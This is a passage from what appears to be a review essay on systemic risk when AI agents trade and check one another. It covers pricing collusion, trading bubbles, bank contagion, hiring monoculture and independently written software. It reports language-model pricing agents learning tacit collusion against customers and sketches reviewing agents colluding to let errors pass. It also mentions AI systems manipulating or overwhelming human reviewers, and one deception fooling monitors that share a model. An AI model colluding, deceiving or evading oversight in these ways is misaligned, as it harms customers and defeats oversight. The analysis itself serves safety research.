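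Rules also have a theoretical limit. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) cites a proof that when contracts can't cover every situation, no mechanism can fully close the gap between what self-interested agents do and what would be best for the group. Agents that give some weight to the group's welfare can close it, so the market designer still depends on how developers train the agents.

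### Safer agents may lose business

Safety checks take time and computing power. Suppose two AI agents read ordinary payslips equally accurately, but one charges half a cent more because it also checks each document for hidden instructions from an attacker. Customers who can't see the difference will buy the cheaper one, and the careful seller will have to drop the check or leave the market. Economists call this adverse selection, and Tomašev and colleagues regard it as a critical risk. They propose safety certificates that would let careful sellers charge more, but they admit that the risks of a complex task are often hard to estimate in advance.

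Speed may matter even more than price. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents look for suitable businesses, such as Mexican restaurants, and negotiate with the businesses' agents. Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, so responding quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. A seller that paused to run a safety check would often lose the sale to one that didn't.

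Trials with real goods suggest that customers may not notice what they are missing. In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each to spend in an office market (*Project Deal*, 2026). Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then haggled without further human input. In the version whose deals were honoured, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

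Anthropic ran three other versions of the market at the same time. In two of the four, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the stronger Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are large differences given the median price of $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one of these two markets and Haiku in the other, and 11 of them preferred their Haiku results. If people can't tell that an agent got them a worse price, they are also unlikely to notice that it runs fewer safety checks.

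Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel in which employees in six offices each sent an agent to trade a book. After a five-minute chat, the agents' rankings of ten books agreed with their owners' on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The agents traded well, but the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. When the researchers re-ran each market dozens of times, the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

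Both trials were friendly markets among colleagues, and Claude represented every party. They are good evidence that agents can trade for people, but neither tested whether a market keeps working when its agents share a fault. Research simulations often use a single model too. *BazaarBench* (2026), which tests for safety failures in second-hand trading, starts with 100 agents that all run on the same model.

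### Whether visible transactions are easier to govern

The main safety claim in *Distributional AGI Safety* is that a market may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can monitor and control transactions between agents but can't see one large model's reasoning. The simulated town gives this some support. When victims could report crimes from anywhere, a shared record of signed actions proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% for witnesses alone. The software that blocked crimes did not need to interpret an agent's reasons for attempting them.

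The language models in such a market are still opaque. Tomašev and colleagues accept this, since they also require every agent to be individually aligned. A company can also log and block the external actions of a single model. The market's added benefit is that people can see the requests that pass between specialists, which Drexler also relied on.

Reading a message also doesn't necessarily reveal what effect it will have. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that their rules can't determine whether a permitted message misleads its reader. Pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without exchanging any messages. Openness can do harm when it gives the agents themselves more information. In *Agent Bazaar*, sellers that saw more of their competitors' prices undercut one another more aggressively, which made a ruinous price war worse.

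The market's boundary is another weak point. Agents are useful because they affect the real world, but every connection that lets them do so can also carry harm out of the market. *Virtual Agent Economies* says that a completely sealed sandbox would be useless. It also warns that on the current path an agent economy will emerge by accident, with open connections to the human economy that no single actor can close. The later paper's insulation rule needs wide agreement, because any company that finds the sandbox too restrictive could run its agents outside it.

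People can't check everything that crosses the boundary. If 10,000 agents each made one important request an hour and a review took two minutes, the market would need about 333 reviewers working at all times. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a capable system might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate human reviewers. Automated reviewers could keep up, but they might miss the same problems the agents miss.

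Whoever runs the directory, the records and the circuit breakers could abuse that position. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues put an honest organisation in charge of the simulated town, there were no crimes. A dishonest organisation let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its own false accusations against others. A record that every party checked for itself prevented all of this in ten runs, though the agents had no means of attacking the record system. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, thinks a few platforms will probably each control their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms.

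Tomašev and colleagues do not expect any one safeguard to be enough, so they rely on several layers, which they say will be robust if their failures are largely uncorrelated. Suppose there are four layers and each misses 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, one attack in 10,000 gets past all four. If a common cause determines the result for all four layers 30% of the time, as in Anchan and Sen's model of voters, about 3% of attacks get through, 300 times as many.

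Several of the proposal's safeguards could fail together from a common cause. An agent's reputation, role and ownership all depend on its entry in the central directory, so anyone who corrupted the directory would weaken several safeguards at once. AI systems would also judge whether agents had fulfilled contracts, decide who loses a deposit, and help monitor the market. If these systems all ran on one model, the same deception might fool all of them.

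### When prices stop being informative

Hadfield and Koh discuss many of the same institutions, but they treat them as open questions for economists and pay more attention to prices. Agents that shop for people will sometimes misjudge what those people want. According to Hadfield and Koh, prices will still reflect people's wants if each buyer is too small to move the market and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Otherwise, prices may simultaneously mislead everyone who relies on them.

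The experiments so far are not encouraging on this point. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated classic trading experiments with language models in place of people. Prices approached the level that balances supply and demand more slowly than in human markets, or not at all, and goods were less likely to end up with the traders who valued them most. The preference for first offers that Bansal and colleagues found is a worse problem for Hadfield and Koh's condition, because every model had it. Adding more shopping agents would therefore send still more business to the fastest sellers, whatever the quality of their goods, rather than average out the preference.

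## Pricing and trading algorithms that learn to collude

The case for a market of agents depends on competition to restrain each agent. A seller that charges too much should lose customers to a rival. This fails if the rivals earn more by not competing. Collusion means that agents coordinate to their own advantage against the people they serve or sell to, and it doesn't require an agreement. Two petrol stations on the same road can both keep prices high because each expects the other to respond to a price cut with its own. Economists call this tacit collusion and have tested whether software learns it.

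### When collusion pays

In a hypothetical market, two agents sell document reading to banks, and each sets a price every day. If both charge a high price, each earns 10 a day. If both charge the competitive price, at which neither could gain by changing its own price alone, each earns 4. If one undercuts the other's high price, the undercutter earns 18 that day.

If they met only once, each would be tempted to undercut. Repetition changes this, because the other seller can respond. Say that both charge the high price until somebody undercuts, and then charge the competitive price for ever. Let δ be the weight a seller gives to tomorrow's profit compared with today's, so that at δ = 0.9 a profit of 10 tomorrow counts as much as 9 today. The two options are then worth:

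Keep the price high: 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1−δ)

Undercut today: 18 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 18 + 4δ/(1−δ)

Multiplying both by (1−δ) shows that keeping the price high is at least as good when 10 ≥ 18(1−δ) + 4δ, which means δ ≥ 8/14, or about 0.57. In general, collusion can last if

δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit)

The top of the fraction is what a seller gains on the day it undercuts, and the bottom is that gain plus what the seller loses each day afterwards.

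Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, prove that both sellers have to meet this condition, so one impatient seller is enough to break the arrangement. They also cover the case where a seller notices a cut only with probability ρ, which changes the threshold in the example to 8/(8 + 6ρ). The threshold rises from 0.57 when sellers notice every cut to 0.73 when they notice half, and to 0.93 when they notice one in ten.

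More sellers also make collusion harder. If every customer buys from the cheapest of n identical sellers, a seller that slightly undercuts the others takes the cartel's entire profit instead of 1/n of it, and competitive profit is roughly zero. The threshold is then 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.8 for five and 0.99 for a hundred.

Software that reprices daily easily meets even a threshold of 0.99, since at an interest rate of 5% a year, δ from one day to the next is about 0.9999. But meeting the condition only means that collusion could last once it exists, not that agents will learn to collude. The same theory also allows competitive prices to last, so we need experiments to find out which happens.

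### Simple learning programs

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) provided the first strong evidence. It used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimated profits for each possible price in each situation. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and updates the table with the result. In the main experiment, two such programs sold similar products that cost 1 to make. The competitive price was about 1.47, and a cartel would have charged about 1.92. The programs had no information about demand and could not communicate.

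The programs still learned to charge more than the competitive price, and typically captured 70 to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. If both sellers charge the same price, this means a price of about 1.70 to 1.80, or 15 to 22% above the competitive level. When one program cut its price, the other did too, and then both gradually raised their prices again. This temporary punishment is milder than the permanent one in the example, but it serves the same purpose. Calvano and colleagues found similar behaviour with unequal costs, uncertain demand and different numbers of sellers.

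Critics doubted that this could happen outside a simulation. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, which would take decades for a shop that changed its price once an hour. A competitor could also exploit them easily. Other researchers argued that some apparent collusion comes from programs that haven't tried enough other prices, and that programs which also learn what those prices would have earned may compete.

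The learning method matters. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard methods in a harsher market, where the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices. Q-learning wasn't among the seven, so this doesn't refute Calvano and colleagues, but it does show that learning programs don't generally collude. Learning to compete was also slow, taking a median of 600,000 rounds for pairs that had to learn from their own profits alone.

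There is some evidence from real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites a study of German petrol stations which found that profit margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

### Language models collude much faster

Language models don't have to learn from scratch, so the objection about speed doesn't apply to them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds of prices and its own sales and profits, and left notes for itself between rounds. Each was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of its competitor being a computer. Within 300 rounds, the agents were charging well above the competitive price.

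How high prices went depended on wording in the instructions that might seem harmless to a shopkeeper. Profits came close to a cartel's when the instructions repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. When they instead included the point that a lower price usually sells more, the average price was 1.69. Adding that early profits are better than late ones, which should make an agent less patient, did not change that average.

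In some of their notes, the agents warned against starting a price war, which may explain why they kept prices high. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation to earlier rounds, replaced the agent's notes with one of these warnings, and let it choose a price again. On average it charged about 4 cents more. Notes in favour of undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. These effects are small, so avoiding price wars is probably only part of the explanation.

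Better models have not solved the problem. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, the average price was 1.79. Asking a model whether it would collude is no safeguard either, since ChatGPT's response to them was that it would not lead a seller into collusion.

### Whether mixing models helps

If collusion depended on sellers thinking alike, using models from different AI companies should weaken it. Lee tested this with the cheapest models from four providers, in a market with four sellers. A score of 0 means sellers earned competitive profits, and 1 means they earned as much as a cartel. Markets run entirely by Claude scored 0.79 on average, Gemini 0.72 and DeepSeek 0.24. GPT markets scored −0.15 because their prices mostly drifted so high that customers stopped buying, not because sellers competed fiercely.

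Mixing models made no significant difference overall, with mixed markets averaging 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40. The market with two Gemini and two Claude sellers scored 0.92, higher than the markets with only Gemini or only Claude sellers. The market with one seller from each company was much better for customers, scoring 0.02, and half of its runs ended near competitive profits. Each mixture had only 20 runs, so most of the individual comparisons are too uncertain to rely on, but they give little reason to think that a second supplier is enough to prevent collusion. Lee also describes an earlier experiment in which pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Outside enforcement reduced collusion in that experiment, but telling the models not to collude did not.

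Lee's results also fit the theory poorly, because the sellers rarely punished undercutting. Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 in all 220 cases, and Claude sellers opened at 2.50 in all 220 of theirs. Both lowered their prices for about 30 rounds and then mostly stopped. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers responded with a price cut only 22% of the time and Claude sellers 18%. In markets with Gemini, DeepSeek benefited from this by charging about 6 cents less and earning more, so a regulator looking for the seller that kept prices up would identify the one that profited least.

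In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price stayed at 3.00, far above the cartel price of 2.05, and each seller earned less than half of what it would have made by competing. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. It looks more like a pricing error that four copies of one model all made and failed to correct, though it can be hard to tell such a common-mode failure from collusion from the outside.

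### What breaks collusion

Keppo and colleagues tested several possible remedies with versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1, running each arrangement ten times. They told "patient" agents to care about future profits and "short-sighted" agents to care only about the current round.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient models | 1.80 | 1.47 | +22% |
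| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 1.47 | +10% |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 1.47 | +7% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 1.78 | 1.47 | +21% |
| A model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 1.47 | +8% |
| A model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 1.47 | +2% |
| Three patient models | 2.00 | 1.37 | +46% |
| Four patient models | 1.63 | 1.33 | +23% |
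| Five patient models | 1.51 | 1.31 | +15% |

The last three percentages differ from the 36%, 11% and 3% that Keppo and colleagues report. They compared every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as sellers join. Five sellers still charged noticeably more than the competitive price for a five-seller market, although they never settled on a stable price. Three sellers charged the full cartel price. Adding sellers does eventually reduce overcharging, but going from two to three increased it.

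Impatience and hidden prices both weakened collusion, as the theory predicts. Using a different kind of program also had a large effect, but changing the size of the model had almost none. This fits Lee's finding about mixing providers. Language models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, probably including the same economics textbooks, whereas a Q-learning program isn't trained on text at all. If this explains the results, agents have to differ in more than their supplier for diversity to reduce collusion.

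Companies can also weaken collusion through the way they connect a model to the market, which an audit of only the model and its instructions would miss. Bichler and colleagues found that agents kept prices high when they saw the full record of recent prices, including the rival's, and set a new price every round, even in the market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Other agents saw only a summary of their own profits, and every 25 or 50 rounds they chose a set of probabilities from which software drew the actual prices. When these agents faced each other, prices moved towards the competitive level.

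### AI speculators

Collusion works differently among financial traders. If several speculators learn that a share is worth more than its price, they compete by rushing to buy. This pushes the price up quickly and leaves each of them less profit. They would earn more if they all bought slowly.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) used Q-learning programs as the speculators in a simulated market. The programs learned, without communicating, to hold back from aggressive trading, for two different reasons. The first applied when there was little random trading. The others could then tell from a sudden price move that a speculator had traded too aggressively, and they responded by trading aggressively themselves, which is the same punishment that sustains high prices in shops.

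When there was a lot of random trading, the programs couldn't detect cheating, but they still avoided aggressive trades. An aggressive trade sometimes lost a lot of money through bad luck. The program then lowered its estimate of that strategy's value and hardly ever tried it again, even if it was profitable on average. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, calls the mechanism that depends on detecting cheating "artificial intelligence" and the one that depends on overreacting to losses "artificial stupidity". At moderate levels of random trading, neither worked well, and the programs competed.

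In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial commentator Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be secret agreements without agreements. This is a fair point about blame, especially about the second mechanism, where each program makes the same mistake by itself. It matters less to everyone else in the market, because in both cases shares become harder to trade and prices carry less information about what the shares are worth.

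A follow-up paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, also by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, is more worrying for stability. It lets the speculators plan ahead in a simulated market that includes trend followers, who buy because a price is rising, and investors who would normally bet against an overpriced share but have limited means to do so. Knowledge at Wharton covered the paper in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026).

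In an invented example, good news raises the true value of a share from 100 to 110. The speculators buy together and push the price to 115. Trend followers see the rise and buy from the speculators, carrying the price to 120 before it drops back to 110. Speculators who bought at an average of 108 and sold at 117 have made 9 a share, mostly at the expense of trend followers who bought near the top. Each speculator is tempted to sell before the others do, which would end the bubble early, so the scheme needs the same kind of restraint as shops colluding on a high price, and the programs learned the scheme without communicating.

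Goldstein thinks such results should carry over to real markets, because AI agents, unlike human subjects, can't tell a laboratory from the real thing. But the results will carry over only if the simulated market also resembles a real one, where trend followers may learn from their losses and new traders can enter to bet against a bubble. The simulations show that the scheme is possible, but not how common it would be.

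### From high prices to system failure

Overcharging harms customers, but it isn't a systemic failure. If two document readers charge every bank 22% too much, lending continues at a slightly higher cost. Collusion may even save some sellers that a price war would have ruined. Bubbles are more dangerous, because a sudden fall can hurt many investors at once, including those who had no part in the scheme. Traders can also cause such a fall without colluding, if they react alike.

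Collusion does more lasting damage to the value of a second opinion. A bank asks two sellers for quotes so that it can check one against the other. If the sellers collude and both quote 1.80, the bank will reasonably conclude that 1.80 is the going rate, and further quotes from the same cartel would only make it more confident.

The same problem could arise among agents that check each other's work. Suppose two agents review each other's loan files. Each earns 10 if both let errors pass, 4 if both report them, and 18 if it reports the other's errors while its own go unreported. These payoffs match the document sellers' profits, so mutual leniency can last whenever δ is at least 0.57. No pricing experiment has tested this, but it would be worse than a high price, because a bank can see what it pays but may not find out about the errors until the loans go bad.

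It is also easier to prevent collusion among checkers than among sellers. The pricing experiments mostly support Drexler's view that limits on memory and information make collusion fragile, and wiping a checker's memory between files in effect sets δ to zero. A developer can also hide one checker's verdicts from another, but buyers need to see prices, and a rival's agent can usually see whatever buyers can.

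## Banks and employers whose separate choices make them fail alike

Agents can become alike without colluding, when each does what is best for itself. The whole group may then lose, whereas colluding sellers gain from acting alike, at their customers' expense. Economists have studied how this happens among banks and employers, mostly with small mathematical models.

### Banks that spread their risks in the same way

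A bank that holds several kinds of asset is usually less likely to fail than a bank that holds only one. But Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, showed that this diversification makes a crisis in which all the banks fail together more likely.

Take two banks and two assets, A and B, whose losses are independent. Each asset loses 6 with probability 10%, 20 with probability 2%, and otherwise nothing. A bank fails if it loses more than 5.

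If one bank holds only A and the other only B, each fails 12% of the time, and both fail together 1.4% of the time (0.12²).

Now let the banks swap half their holdings, so that each has half of A and half of B. Each bank fails if the two assets together lose more than 10, which happens if at least one asset loses 20 (1 − 0.98² = 3.96%) or both lose 6 (0.1² = 1%). Each bank therefore fails 5.0% of the time, less than half as often as before. But the banks now have identical holdings, so they always fail together, and joint failures are more than three times as common.

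The swap changes who bears a loss but not its total size. A loss of 6 on one asset, which would have sunk one bank, becomes a loss of 3 at each bank, and both survive. But a loss of 20, which would also have sunk only one bank, becomes a loss of 10 at each and sinks both.

Whether the swap is good for society depends on how much worse a joint failure is than two separate ones. Suppose each bank failure costs 1, and both banks failing at once costs an extra C because no healthy bank is left to take over their customers. The expected cost is 0.24 + 0.0144C without the swap and 0.0992 + 0.0496C with it, so the swap does more harm than good if C is above 4. The banks have no reason to work this out, since the swap makes each of them safer whatever C is.

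One bank alone can raise the chance that both fail. If the first bank splits its holdings equally between the two assets and the second still holds only B, they fail together 3.2% of the time instead of 1.4%. The second bank fails as often as before, but more of its failures now coincide with the first bank's.

Wagner's own model doesn't rely on these particular numbers. *How dark is the dark side of diversification?* (Cadenas, Gzyl and Park, 2020) restates it with two banks and two assets. Each asset is equally likely to end up with any value between 0 and s, and a bank fails if its holdings are worth less than d. The chance that both banks fail is d²/s² if they hold different assets and 2d²/s² if they each split their holdings equally between the two. If d is a tenth of s, diversifying cuts each bank's risk of failure from 10% to 2% but raises the chance that both fail from 1% to 2%.

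Cadenas and colleagues accept this arithmetic but argue that the conclusion depends on how risk is measured. Banks and their regulators often use "value at risk", the loss that a bank will not exceed at a given level of confidence. On that measure, they find that diversification lowers risk for the system as well as for each bank. However, they measure the system's risk by combining the two banks' positions as if they had merged, so one bank's surplus can cover the other's losses. Separate banks do not normally allow this. If systemic risk means everything failing at once, the chance of joint failure is the more relevant measure.

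In 2011, Nicholas Beale and colleagues called this conflict the regulator's dilemma, because the holdings that make each bank safest may not make the system safest. They suggested encouraging banks to diversify in different ways. With four independent assets, one bank could split its money equally between A and B, and the other between C and D. Each would still fail 5.0% of the time, but they would fail together only 0.25% of the time. This is better than either earlier arrangement, but it requires twice as many independent assets. Buyers of AI face a similar shortage. A bank that wants three unrelated models to vote on each loan, none of them used by a rival, may not find enough on sale.

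### When links absorb a shock and when they spread it

Banks can also fail together because they owe each other money. *Financial Contagion* (Allen and Gale, 2000) models four regions whose customers need cash at different times. In an example with invented numbers, the banks in each region hold 50 in cash. Customers in two regions want to withdraw 60, and customers in the other two want 40. If the regions keep deposits with each other, those with spare cash can cover the others' shortfall of 10, and no bank has to sell long-term investments early at a heavy loss.

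But if one region needs another 10, total withdrawals come to 210 while total cash is still 200. Deposits in other regions move cash around without creating any. Every region would rather withdraw those deposits than sell its investments, so they all withdraw, the withdrawals cancel out, and the troubled region's banks may go bankrupt. Its neighbours' deposits there then lose value, which can bankrupt the neighbours' banks too.

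Allen and Gale found that the pattern of links between regions determines whether a crisis spreads. If each of four regions has deposits in all the others, each takes a small loss and survives. If each region has deposits only in the next one, the first neighbour takes a large loss, and a shock of the same size can spread through all four.

That suggests that more links are safer. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, showed that this is true only up to a certain size of shock. In their model, each of n banks normally earns a, and has to pay v to outside creditors such as depositors before it repays other banks. Each bank therefore has a − v to spare. One bank then suffers a loss of ε. It uses up its own spare money and passes on the rest, ε − (a − v), to the banks it owes. If it owes the same amount to all n − 1 others, they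 survive as long as each one's share of the loss is smaller than its own spare money:

[ε − (a − v)] / (n − 1) < a − v, which means ε < n(a − v)

The right-hand side is the spare money of the whole system. If the loss is smaller than that, the safest network is one in which every bank owes every other bank, and only the bank that suffered the loss fails. If the loss is larger, every bank in that network fails. Similarly, the two banks that swapped assets can together absorb a loss of 10, and both fail if the loss is larger.

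The table applies the model to ten banks that each have 2 to spare, so the threshold is 20. It assumes that the debts between banks are large enough to pass on losses, and that a bank in trouble gets nothing for selling its investments early.

| Who owes whom | Banks that fail after a loss of 15 | Banks that fail after a loss of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank owes only the next one, in a ring | 7 | 10 |
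| Each bank owes all the others equally | 1 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five, with equal debts inside each group | 5 | 5 |

In the ring, each bank absorbs 2 of the loss and passes the rest to the next bank, so seven banks fail before the loss of 15 runs out. The separate groups do worse than the full network after the smaller loss and better after the larger one. But after the larger loss, the failed group's outside creditors lose 15, compared with only 5 for outside creditors in the full network, because there all ten banks use up their spare money first.

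The best network therefore depends on which shocks are likely. The survey *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020) cites a model in which the best network has no links if large shocks are likely and connects everyone if most shocks are small. Banks won't necessarily choose the better network on their own. In an earlier version of their paper, Acemoglu and colleagues found that banks consider how their lending and possible failure affect their immediate creditors, but not the rest of the network.

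### Two employers and one better algorithm

In the bank models, things go wrong only after a bad event, but Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that employers can lose from making the same choice even without one. In their model, two employers each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or with a more accurate algorithm, but if both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking.

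In a small example, two employers choose from one outstanding candidate, worth 10 to an employer, and several ordinary ones, worth 0 after wages. Each employer's recruiters rank the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 80% of the time. Otherwise, they rank that candidate last. The algorithm and the two teams of recruiters all err independently of one another.

If both employers use their own recruiters, the outstanding candidate misses out only if both teams overlook them. Someone therefore hires them 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²), which is worth 4.2 to each employer on average. If both use the algorithm, the second employer overlooks anyone the first overlooked, so the chance that someone hires the outstanding candidate falls to 80%, worth 4.0 to each employer on average.

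If only one employer uses the algorithm, it hires the candidate 80% of the time when it chooses first and 32% of the time when it chooses second, because the other employer must first overlook them (0.4 × 0.8). The average is 56%, which is worth 5.6. The same calculation gives the other employer 3.6. The table shows what an employer gains on average from each choice.

| This employer uses | The other uses its own recruiters | The other uses the algorithm |
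|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiters | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| The algorithm | 5.6 | 4.0 |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the other employer does, so both adopt it and end up with 4.0 instead of 4.2. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow down everyone's journey.

They prove that some algorithm will have this effect whenever two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate evaluators disagree about who is best, each one's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, an employer that chooses second must do better if the employer before it used a less accurate ranking. Both conditions hold in the example, but neither always holds. In one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. With a different pattern of errors and 15 candidates, an employer can do better by using the same ranking as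 its rival than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

The losses also tend to be modest. The loss is about 5% in the example, and Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate about 4% in a simple case with three candidates. In one of their cases with three employers and four candidates, each employer gets 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. They can construct much worse cases, including some where the hires cost more than they are worth. The problem disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. In the example, two employers who share it do better than two who don't once it is right more than 84% of the time.

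*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that employers lose little from being offered a shared algorithm they can refuse. It adds that one shared system could combine all the information that separate evaluators would use. If a shared ranking put a candidate first whenever either of two teams of recruiters did, it would find the outstanding candidate 84% of the time, and adding the algorithm's opinion would raise this to about 97%. But this works only if somebody keeps paying for separate recruiters, and every employer would still depend on a single system.

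*Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) studies firms that share a ranking of applicants and waste effort by interviewing the same people. It finds that firms can do far better if each considers how the others will use the ranking, instead of simply starting at the top.

### What shared screening does to applicants

In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) extended the analysis to markets with many employers, where applicants also choose between offers. They found an even stronger case for separate judgement from the employers' point of view. An applicant needs a high enough rating from only one employer. When there are many employers and extreme errors are rare, a strong applicant will almost certainly get one, while a weak applicant almost certainly won't. The employers together therefore hire nearly all the best people, even though each judges applicants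 poorly.

The result for applicants is more favourable to shared screening. If every employer uses the same score and the same pass mark, anyone who passes at one passes at all and can pick their favourite. In Peng and Garg's model, everyone hired under shared screening gets their first choice. Under separate screening, many people settle for a lower choice because their favourite employer happened to underrate them.

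In this model, shared screening changes who goes without a job but not how many people do, because the number of jobs is fixed. In one simulation, 1,000 people apply for 500 jobs at 25 firms, so 500 go without under either system. A strong applicant who would almost certainly have found work under separate screening may get nothing under shared screening. That applicant might still prefer shared screening if a better chance of the ideal job is worth the risk of having none.

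Shared screening also makes it less useful to send many applications. An applicant with an independent 20% chance at each employer has a 49% chance of at least one offer from three applications, and 96% from fifteen. With a shared score, the extra twelve applications give a successful applicant more choice but don't help someone who scored too low. Peng and Garg consider this smaller benefit from extra applications an advantage in college admissions, where applying is expensive and richer students tend to apply to more places.

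This is a good answer to the claim that shared algorithms must shut out more people, as long as employers fill the same number of jobs either way. It is weaker for loans, because a bank can lend less. If every bank's document reader misreads the same kind of payslip, rejecting those applicants doesn't necessarily free up loans for anyone else. Assuming a fixed number of jobs also rules out a systemic failure, because it means hiring never stops. Kim, Garg and colleagues later tested some of these predictions with real language models and résumés in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025).

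### Why too few agents are different

In both the bank and hiring examples, being different mostly benefits others. An employer that keeps its own recruiters while its rival uses the algorithm gives up 0.4 but makes its rival 1.6 better off. Diversity is therefore a positive externality, which people tend to undersupply. *Inefficient Diversification* (Bimpikis, 2012) describes the same problem as a negative externality, in which banks that diversify alike may harm their depositors by failing together more often.

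The rival in the hiring example could afford to pay the other employer to stay different. Two employers might manage this, but thousands of companies that don't know which models the others use could not. A regulator could instead charge companies more for using a model that many others already use, much as Tomašev and colleagues would charge agents for near-duplicate entries in a database. Wagner's analysis suggests that more diversified banks should have to hold more capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. The analysis based on value at risk suggests the opposite, so a regulator would have to decide which risk to reduce before setting the charge.

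Developers might also be able to make models differ with fewer resources. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) asked whether one dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all make the same mistake. Retraining with different random choices can help if the mistakes come from random choices during training. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for certain learning methods, when models are retrained this way, the chance that they all get a particular case wrong falls exponentially as the number of models grows.

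Retraining doesn't help if the data are missing something. If one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a small group of well-qualified people, a dataset of 1,000 applicants has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Every model trained on it may then reject the whole group. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 applicants. A company that buys three models trained on the same data may therefore get some diversity, but not where the data lack the relevant information.

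### How AI agents differ from banks

In the bank models, sharing a loss makes it smaller for each bank, so a loss of 20 can become ten losses of 2. An error in a message doesn't shrink when it is shared. If a document reader sends a misread income to ten other agents, all ten receive the full error. Dense links may still help if they let agents compare several independent sources, but an agent that accepts what it receives without checking gets none of the protection that dense links give banks against small shocks.

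Banks also have capital, which can absorb losses from many causes. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no equivalent, because money set aside can't undo an irreversible action. They conclude that only prevention works against such harm, though this follows partly from their assumption that no reviewer can intercept the action in time. They also expect companies to spend too little on prevention, since much of the benefit goes to others.

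The assumption that shocks are independent may also not carry over to AI agents. Acemoglu and colleagues mostly study a single shock to one bank, while an attacker can choose a weakness that many agents share. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a monoculture is an attractive target. If finding a flaw takes the same effort however many agents have it, each additional agent makes the attack more profitable. An adversary usually can't use one method to bankrupt every bank that invests in the same assets.

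Allen and Gale also assume that everyone has complete information. But an AI agent's mistake can go unnoticed for months while other agents act on it. A regulator then has no obvious moment of failure at which to step in.

A shared fault is easier to repair in AI models than in banks, because a developer can correct every copy of a model with a single update, but nobody can replace every bank's lost capital that easily. In a more varied population, each supplier has to find and fix the fault in its own model. If people notice faults while they are still minor, a monoculture might therefore be faulty for less time. We can't tell from the bank models how much this matters, because their shocks arrive all at once and leave no time for repairs.

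## Independently written programs that failed on the same inputs

Banks that hold the same assets have a reason to fail together. A company might hope to keep its AI agents from failing together by buying them from teams that work separately. Engineers tried this with ordinary software in the late 1970s, using a method called N-version programming. Several teams separately write the same program from the same specification. All the versions run on every input, and a voting step selects the majority's answer.

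Separately written versions of a program should contain different mistakes, unlike copies, which all contain the same ones. By the mid-1980s, Airbus was using two such versions to control the wing flaps of its A310. Swedish railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs gave different results. Some supporters thought that voting on the versions' outputs could make up for careless programming, and one suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists.

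The case for voting assumed that the versions would fail independently. If three programs each fail independently on one input in a thousand, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

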